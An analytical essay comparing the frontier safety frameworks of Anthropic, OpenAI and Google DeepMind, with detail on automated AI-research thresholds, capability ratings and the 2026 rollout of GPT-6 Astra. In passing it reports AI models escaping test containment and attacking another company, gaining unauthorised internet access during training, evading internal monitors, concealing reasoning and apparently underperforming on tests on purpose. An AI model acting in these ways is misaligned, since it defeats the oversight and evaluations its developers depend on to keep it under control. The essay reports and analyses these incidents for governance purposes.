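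Two comparisons are needed because they can give different results if ordinary progress slows. For example, the fastest earlier pace might have been 9-fold a year, while human researchers alone could now manage only 3-fold. If AI brings the total back to 9-fold, it has doubled the rate, since two years of 3-fold progress (3 × 3 = 9) now take one year, but the field is moving no faster than before. Anthropic revised the wording in July 2026 to make clear that this case would not count, because the pace might well stay constant. It says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

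Earlier versions also had a lower threshold, which was easier to picture. Williams and Freund explain that, from March 2025, a model would have reached "AI R&D-4" if it could fully do the job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. Dramatic acceleration was a separate, higher threshold, "AI R&D-5", and version 3.0 kept only that one. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements, which would give some warning before a model reaches the current threshold.

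### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering its released models and some internal ones. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final judgement about risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from competitors' models.

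These judgements became harder as the models improved. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but said that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the AI R&D-4 threshold in version 3.0. The timing looks convenient, but the rewrite changed much more than this threshold, and Anthropic had already prepared most of the analysis that crossing it would have required.

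Outsiders can see only part of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes a private document that Anthropic gave METR for the February 2026 Risk Report, containing results from its monitoring for signs that research was speeding up and details of a staff survey. Employees' opinions are useful evidence about how much AI helps them, but they are much less objective than a laboratory test.

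Biological risk is similarly hard to measure. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing them does not prove that the risk is high, because answering questions about a virus is easier than growing one. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that better models are available by the time they finish.

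In its September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. In November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons of these kinds. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

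### A threshold met in advance

The verdict on the automated research threshold was the most complicated. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR saw the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

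The data are far too imprecise to show whether a difference of 0.03 is real. METR's later estimate of 1.9, based on benchmark scores since October 2025, has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In Anthropic's example, that interval corresponds to a gain of between 27-fold and about 470-fold in a year, and the threshold of 81-fold is well within that range. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

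Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and it disclosed its position in investor filings. On 2 November it warned that it might imminently meet the threshold. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that the model did not appear to meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had determined the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

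Zinner explains that the two documents are consistent because one assesses a single model and the other assesses where the company's research is heading. Under the policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold if it observes or expects a doubled rate of progress. Counting expected progress makes sense for a safety policy because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for a clear trend would take precautions too late. But the threshold is no longer a test of a model in the ordinary sense, since the company has met it without identifying any current model that meets it.

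A forecast is also harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic has not said which future models it expects to speed up progress, by how much or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

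It is not entirely clear what the determination requires. Anthropic plans to keep and analyse records of all critical AI development at this threshold to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans to find jailbreaks more effectively than the outsiders who compete for its rewards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed an earlier version of that goal, limited to chemical and biological weapons, on 6 October.

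Independent review is less certain. Anthropic must obtain it for a heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, defined in the policy as one that crosses the automated research threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold only because of what it expects, it could argue that it has no such model yet. That argument would go against the policy's evident purpose, since the separate list of plans for the threshold includes external review. Anthropic could remove the doubt by applying the requirement from the date of the determination.

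### Was version 3 a retreat?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. This implied that the company would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment, and the company now says it cannot promise to follow its recommendations for the industry unilaterally.

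Anthropic gives three main reasons. First, its uncertainty about whether models had crossed thresholds made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Second, politics had turned towards competition and growth, so governments were slow to regulate. Third, some precautions required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to take alone. For example, the think tank RAND considers SL5, the standard it defined for security against the most capable state hackers, currently unachievable without help from national security agencies.

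These reasons rest on the claim that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real. They point out that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should then push harder for regulation, which would bind its competitors too.

They also show that the old commitment was weaker than it sounded. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest change at Anthropic, writes in his personal defence of it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company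 could always revise the policy, although it was easy to get the impression that it had bound itself.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. He thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep them. The escape clause is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke the letter of its policy, but it doesn't answer Mowshowitz well, because a footnote doesn't correct the impression that the executive summary creates. Williams and Freund, who are more sympathetic to the change, agree that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

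The best argument for version 3 is that it should make Anthropic more likely to admit that a model has crossed a high threshold, by reducing the consequences of doing so. Under the old policy, an admission could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work, so it had a reason not to make one. OpenAI had the opposite incentive under its contract with Microsoft, because declaring AGI would have freed it from obligations. The determination of 10 November is some evidence that version 3 makes admissions more likely, but there are other explanations. METR had just published its findings, and American law punishes companies that mislead investors in a share offering.

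Williams and Freund worry mainly that, without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators, and a pause would have been a credible warning to others. Williams and Freund expect a weaker reaction to a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and justifies carrying on. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In a second post, Mowshowitz calls version 3 a plan of action that Anthropic can change at any time, so everything depends on trusting the company.

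Anthropic has since slowed down in some ways. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that it delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and paused general releases of new frontier models. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, though Dario Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the same announcement.

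The policy's plan for the automated research threshold required none of these delays. In a separate appendix, Anthropic promises to delay work as needed in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker. Anthropic will rarely be able to establish that either situation holds, because competitors keep much of the relevant information secret. Its leadership decides whether to slow down in all other cases.

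## What do OpenAI's High and Critical levels measure?

OpenAI's High and Critical levels describe what a model can do, unlike Anthropic's ASLs, which now describe the company's precautions. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates its leading models separately on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model can be Critical in one area and below High in another, and no rating covers general ability. The ratings don't take safeguards into account, and OpenAI decides separately whether its safeguards make a very capable model safe enough to release.

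### From four grades to two

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was the company's first plan for tracking catastrophic risks from increasingly powerful models. It graded risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI would not release a model graded above Medium or continue developing one graded Critical. Both limits applied to the grade a model received with safeguards in place, so a model with dangerous abilities could still qualify for release if refusals and filters lowered its grade to Medium or below.

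Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, dropped the two lower grades and separated abilities from safeguards. OpenAI now tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best available tools, to estimate what a determined attacker could get from it. It then judges the safeguards on other evidence, such as how much effort expert testers need to defeat them. Previously, OpenAI repeated the ability tests on the safeguarded model, a method it calls "flawed" in the change log. That seems right, because a model that refuses every test question may still answer when someone rephrases it.

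The new version is more permissive about Critical models. OpenAI can continue developing one, and release it, if it concludes that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier position that it would not release anything above medium risk. The old limits also took account of safeguards, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. But the old version required a specific grade before release, and the new one does not define "sufficiently" by any grade or number.

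OpenAI said it removed the Low and Medium levels because it didn't use them in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical essay, accepts that every decent model would be at least Medium, but argues that having four levels made it easier to compare models and to think about how dangerous each level was. The self-improvement ratings support the essay's point. OpenAI rated both o3 in 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 below High, so the ratings don't show how much progress happened between them.

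### Five criteria for tracking

The framework deals only with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This is far above the 50 casualties or $1 billion in the American state laws. OpenAI tracks an ability closely, with thresholds and regular tests, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the ability to severe harm.
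- Measurable: tests can closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the scale in the definition.
- Net new: nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

These criteria exclude some serious problems. A chatbot that slowly worsened the mental health of millions of people might fail the last criterion, because there could be time to notice and respond. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, saying that it did not meet the criteria and needed solutions across society. OpenAI still covers the subject in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a risk tier for harmful manipulation.

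OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second list, of "research categories", which it studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. It argued that nobody can fully assess nuclear risks without classified information. The list also includes a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to undermine its safeguards, and to deliberately underperform in tests.

Self-improvement fits the criteria awkwardly because faster research is not itself a harm. OpenAI tracks it because a rapid, hard-to-follow rise in ability could have severe, irreversible consequences. This argument is reasonable, but the path to harm is much less specific than for a virus or a cyberattack.

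### The thresholds and what they require

In general, a High model significantly increases an existing kind of danger, while a Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind with no ready precedent. Each category has its own version of these definitions.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without people |
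| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Can fully automate AI research |

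A High model needs strict security during development to prevent theft of its weights. Before release, a model that is High in biology or cybersecurity also needs protections against misuse. Before large-scale use inside the company, OpenAI adds protections against a model that is High in cybersecurity acting on its own, because a model that can hack into other computers might also escape from OpenAI's.

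*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critical essay, observes that High triggers only the security controls for self-improvement. The framework does mention a report on misaligned behaviour for models that are High in any category, but lists it among potential responses to long-range autonomy, one of the research categories. Security against theft is useful here, but it would do little to stop a model from quietly sabotaging the research it was helping with.

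A Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Version 2 did not specify these safeguards. For all three categories, it required OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

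All the decision-makers are inside OpenAI. Certain scores on automated tests, set in advance, suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. Staff can follow up the tests with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints, reviews the results and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

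### Astra's four weeks

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated it High in both biology and cybersecurity. In the Hugging Face incident later that month, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked another company. Astra, which was still in development, was not involved.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model could act as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

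On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with much other work on Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the framework because future models needed a broader approach. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any part of AI development over safety.

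On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first model to receive that rating. In the same announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, the day Brockman spoke of the "AGI era". The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers got it first and that other paying customers would follow, except those on the cheapest plans. Free users would not get it either. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking capabilities, but a wider programme for defenders was to follow.

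*Path to Astra*, OpenAI's own account, describes the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident. The Critical threshold clearly led to the extra restrictions of 7 August, and a significant amount of work on Astra was still on hold eleven days later. Without the incident, OpenAI might have stopped less work.

Whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule is also debatable. It continued some training and testing of Astra under the stricter controls rather than stopping all development. OpenAI could reply, on a fair reading of the framework, that the duty to halt did not apply while it only suspected Astra was Critical, and that it had specified the safeguards by the time it was sure. But the framework's appendix sets out security practices for High models only, and OpenAI released Astra without adding a Critical equivalent or making the update it had expected to make first. Outsiders therefore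 could not compare Astra's safeguards with a standard written before the company had a model waiting for release.

### Did Astra meet the written definition?

OpenAI relied on three main kinds of evidence. The first was ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent, though some of its success may have come from memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one case in which Astra failed to use the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that.

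OpenAI therefore built a newer test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text. It also found and used two unreported flaws, which it could not have memorised from published reports.

The third kind of evidence came from OpenAI's security experts, who had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts then realised that their copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

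The written definition has two alternative conditions, and OpenAI's plain-language summary of its finding follows the first. That condition requires working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The expert tests are strong evidence that Astra can work without human intervention, since it did so for many hours. They are weaker evidence that it can exploit "many" systems, because they covered two products. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra could attack browsers, phones and cloud databases through unknown flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

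A company that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have used these results to argue for High. OpenAI's summary is also slightly looser than the definition, since it refers to "many well-protected systems" and leaves out the severity levels. I still think OpenAI was right to choose Critical. The framework treats any test result as a minimum estimate of a model's ability, because attackers may find better ways to use the model. Proof that Astra could break into nearly everything would also have come too late to be useful. But the rating was a judgement based on incomplete evidence, and another developer could have read the same definition and chosen a different rating.

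The evidence on safeguards was mixed too. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, against 59 per cent for Sol. But according to the system card, Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its visible reasoning revealed. When testers told it to carry out sabotage, it could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors, which were one of the main safeguards.

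Containment failed again on 20 September, when a research model in training used a network configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It deserves credit for responding quickly, but the breach came less than three weeks after the company had judged its new protections sufficient.

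### The ratings since September

OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the framework by early December, but it has changed its procedures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and prepares "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

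OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, dated 17 November 2026, still uses the three categories and two levels. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has deployed externally at the High level for self-improvement. The finding covers only external deployments, so an unreleased model may have reached that level earlier.

| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | Self-improvement |
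|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 2025 | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | High | Critical | High |

The cybersecurity rating no longer distinguishes between OpenAI's best models. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model for security work, is also rated Critical. Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI may need a higher level, since the current scale would not show that a later model was much more dangerous than Astra.

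The biology rating is less certain than it appears in the table. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra High as a precaution after the model passed the preset score on three of four tests, two of which may have become too easy to be informative. The model did not reach the preset score on any of the four current tests for Critical, three of which were new. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's tests showed little change, but an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some tests and deliberately underperformed. If he is right, a rating that depends on such tests could be too low.

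### When would self-improvement become Critical?

The High threshold is an effect equal to giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI can't observe that effect directly, so it uses tests such as finding the bugs in 41 of its own failed experiments. GPT-6 Astra solved 78 per cent of these but fell short of the preset score for High. In other tests, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model, or improve an existing one within a time limit. These are real research tasks, but succeeding at them doesn't show that a model can choose a good research question or run a training project at the largest scale.

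OpenAI's Critical threshold is full automation of AI research, recognised by either of two indicators. The "leading indicator" is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The "lagging indicator" is a model that causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

One objection is that the second indicator would give its warning too late. OpenAI says such a rapid acceleration could make its oversight inadequate, but the indicator is met only after the acceleration has lasted "several months". OpenAI's example of the faster pace is four weeks for a generational step, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If "several months" means three, or about 13 weeks, OpenAI would make as much progress as in 65 weeks at the 2024 pace, or more than three generations, before meeting the condition.

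This objection applies only partly to the first indicator, which requires no delay and which a company could in principle test for before giving a model large amounts of computing power. But "superhuman" has the same problem here as in the bills on superintelligence, because OpenAI does not specify which scientists the agent must beat, or at what. An agent might run experiments faster than any person and still have worse ideas than a good doctoral student. Without a test for this indicator, the company could easily come to rely on the other one.

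OpenAI's better defence is that the framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached Critical "or are forecasted to reach" it, so the company need not wait for months of data. It did this with GPT-6.2 Astra, imposing new restrictions on 7 August although it had not yet decided that the model was Critical. The High level, which Astra has now reached, is also meant as an earlier warning. By the time a model reaches it, OpenAI should have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need later.

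Measuring acceleration over several months makes sense because new chips, a lucky discovery or the timing of a release could make one month look exceptional. Mowshowitz found it hard to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra was on or above the existing trend in OpenAI's version of a broad capability index, since there were few data points. Sustained progress is also harder to fake than a benchmark score. It is a reasonable way to confirm that research has sped up, so long as OpenAI doesn't wait for it before acting.

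A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody outside OpenAI decides whether the threshold has been crossed. The framework provides for outside testing only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and when such testing is "available and feasible". The GPT-6 Astra system card includes outside evaluations of biology and cybersecurity, but only OpenAI's own tests of self-improvement. Some of these tests use the company's private experiments and its own chips, so other researchers cannot repeat them. The lagging indicator would be even harder to check from outside, because it depends on when OpenAI achieved each improvement and how much of it a model caused.

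OpenAI has legitimate reasons to keep some of this secret, since details of how it speeds up research would help competitors. It could still give an outside group confidential access, as Anthropic did with METR. The new procedures don't provide for this, although OpenAI says it intends to involve external organisations as its approach develops.

The safeguards for GPT-6.2 Astra go further than version 2 requires for High self-improvement. OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened containment during training and testing. It also considered the danger that a model could alter test results or mislead researchers about an experiment, which could corrupt the safety measures for its successors. Such tampering could also corrupt the evidence OpenAI would use to decide whether the next model was Critical, which is a further reason to have someone other than OpenAI check.

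## How do the companies' levels correspond to AGI and superintelligence?

None of the leading companies defines a safety level in terms of AGI or superintelligence. OpenAI opens its Preparedness Framework with its mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but does not use the term in any of its thresholds. Some levels still overlap with AGI because they concern AI research, and a system that can do almost any mental work can also do the work of an AI researcher. The overlap is clearest in Google DeepMind's scheme, which has one level for speeding up AI research and another for automating it.

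### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third leading AI company to adopt a safety framework, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The company published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To set one, the company works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the minimal set of abilities the model would need. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that appear at a lower level of ability.

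| Domain | Type of level | What a model has to do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Tracked | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | None specified |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Critical | Help the same people enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
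| Cyber | Critical | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Critical, exploratory | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe results | 2+ |
| Misalignment | Tracked | Have enough stealth and awareness of its situation that it might significantly undermine human control | None specified |
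| AI research | Critical (acceleration) | Have made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | 3 |
| AI research | Critical (automation) | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security levels follow RAND's five-point scale. Google DeepMind added level 2+, which is RAND's level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-funded non-state groups.

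Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" to identify models that may reach a critical level before their next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans its response. Before the company releases a model that has reached the critical level, staff must write a safety case and an internal body must accept the remaining risk. For the research levels, the same rule applies to risky internal uses, since a model that helps build its successor can do damage without being released.

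Competitors' models can affect the decision to release a model but not the level it is assigned. Google DeepMind measures how much a model helps an attacker compared with a world without generative AI, so a model does not drop below a critical level because a competitor has released a similar one. But the company may decide that releasing its model would add little risk if an equally capable one is already public with weaker safeguards. This is more permissive than it sounds, because two companies could each cite the other's release.

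### Breadth and danger

Most definitions of AGI require a system to do many different things about as well as people do, but a model reaches a company's level by doing one dangerous thing well enough.

A model can therefore reach a company's top level without being AGI. A program that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major browser and operating system, but could not summarise a novel or plan a holiday, would meet OpenAI's Critical definition for cybersecurity. It would score badly on the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, and it could do almost none of the work people are paid for.

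A system could also qualify as AGI without reaching a new company level. Google DeepMind's researchers call a system "Competent AGI" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks. Such a system could probably help a novice about as much as an average biologist could, which might be enough for OpenAI's High level in biology. But OpenAI had already put GPT-5.6 Sol at that level in July 2026, so Competent AGI would not trigger anything new in biology. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity requires abilities well beyond those of the average security professional, so Competent AGI might not reach it unless large numbers of copies made up for each one's limits.

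OpenAI's announcement came close to this second case. Greg Brockman spoke of the "AGI era" on 3 September, but none of GPT-6 Astra's ratings changed. OpenAI had rated the model Critical two days earlier because of its hacking skills, and would have had to do so however Brockman described it.

A system that met one of the more demanding definitions of AGI would also reach some of the companies' levels. METR's definition covers the vast majority of non-physical work, including AI research, so a system that met it could very probably do most of that research. The reverse doesn't hold, since a system that automated all AI research might still be poor at teaching children or negotiating a lease. Automated research is mainly a sign that AGI may follow, because a company with such a system could use it to build a more general one.

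Even that forecast is uncertain. Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, expects substantial automation of AI research soon, but he thinks it could produce faster progress of the familiar kind or could change the nature of AI itself.

### Three thresholds for automated research

All three companies have a threshold for AI that does AI research, and all three allow for more than one way to reach it.

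| | Anthropic | OpenAI (Critical) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces researchers | Entire research staff, at up to five times the cost | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" | Any team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost |
| AI speeds up progress | Double the rate | Five times the 2024 rate, for several months | "Substantially" faster than historical rates |
| Can a forecast count? | Yes, for the rate of progress | Safeguards apply to a forecast level | Not for acceleration, which has to have happened |
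| Security or other response | RAND level 4, as advice to the industry | Halt development until safeguards exist | RAND level 3 for acceleration, 4 for automation |

The replacement thresholds look similar, but the same system could meet one and not another. Suppose AI could do all the research at each company for three times what the researchers cost. That would meet Anthropic's threshold, because the cost is within a factor of five. It probably would not meet Google DeepMind's, which requires an "approximately comparable" cost. OpenAI's sets no limit on cost, but the system would have to be better than human scientists.

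"Any team" in Google DeepMind's threshold is ambiguous. It could mean every team, which would make the threshold nearly as broad as Anthropic's, or at least one team, in which case automating the work of five people who tune software for chips might be enough. The company's reasons for recommending level 4 security support the broad reading. Google DeepMind warns that someone with such a model and enough computing power could reach far more powerful capabilities in a short time, and replacing one small team would be unlikely to make that possible.

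Google DeepMind also explains why it can use its own research record as evidence. Weapons tests have to be cautious because an attacker may work harder than the company's testers to get dangerous help from a model. Google DeepMind does not expect anyone to work much harder than it does at AI research, so a model that has not sped up the company's own research is unlikely to help outsiders much more. The argument is sensible for a company with Google's resources, provided that it measures its own progress honestly.

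### Converting the thresholds to one scale

The thresholds for the rate of progress are easier to compare, because two of them have numbers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which a normal year of progress is worth a 9-fold increase in compute. If progress runs at *m* times the normal rate, the gain in a year is

$$9^{m}$$

At Anthropic's threshold, *m* is 2 and the gain is 81-fold. OpenAI's threshold is a generation of improvement in a fifth of the 2024 time, so *m* is 5:

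$$9^{5} = 59{,}049$$

OpenAI requires this pace for only several months, so the table also gives the gain over three.

| Rate of progress | Multiple of normal | Gain in three months | Gain in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, in Anthropic's example | 1 | 1.7-fold | 9-fold |
| METR's estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 | 2.8-fold | 65-fold |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 3-fold | 81-fold |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | 5 | 16-fold | 59,000-fold |
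| Google DeepMind's acceleration level | Not specified | – | – |

The gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds is even wider if compute only triples each year, as in Anthropic's example. A 59,049-fold gain is ten triplings. Compute would supply one, so researchers would need the other nine from better methods, compared with three at Anthropic's threshold.

These figures are only illustrative, because the companies use different baselines. OpenAI compares progress with 2024. When Anthropic clarified its wording in April, it noted that it had once referred to "2018 – 2024 AI progress", but it no longer ties its baseline to particular years. If Anthropic's baseline is faster than OpenAI's 2024 pace, its threshold is harder to reach than the table suggests. But doubling Anthropic's baseline would exceed five times the 2024 pace only if that baseline were more than 2.5 times as fast as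 the 2024 pace. OpenAI also counts generations of models, and nobody has shown that the step from o1 to o3 equals any particular increase in compute.

The likely order is still fairly clear. OpenAI's lower threshold, High, comes first because it only requires a benefit equal to giving each researcher a good engineering assistant. GPT-6.2 Astra has already reached it. Google DeepMind's acceleration level and Anthropic's doubling come next. A 50 per cent increase might count as "substantial", which would put Google DeepMind's level before Anthropic's, but Anthropic can act on a forecast, as it did in November when it announced that it had met its threshold. OpenAI's fivefold acceleration is much further off, since even the top of METR's range for Anthropic, 2.8, is little more than half of that.

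The companies could therefore announce very different things about equally capable systems. In late 2026, Anthropic had met its highest research threshold and OpenAI had reached only the lower of its two, but this does not show that Anthropic's systems were more capable.

### How far automated research has got

Direct tests suggest that AI agents can do most of the engineering in AI research but are still poor at the rest. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers. For each paper the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

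The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had proposed ideas close to the authors' own, but dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours, after trying the ideas on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers criticised the design of the research, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both spent less than half of their budget for model use.

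Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures.

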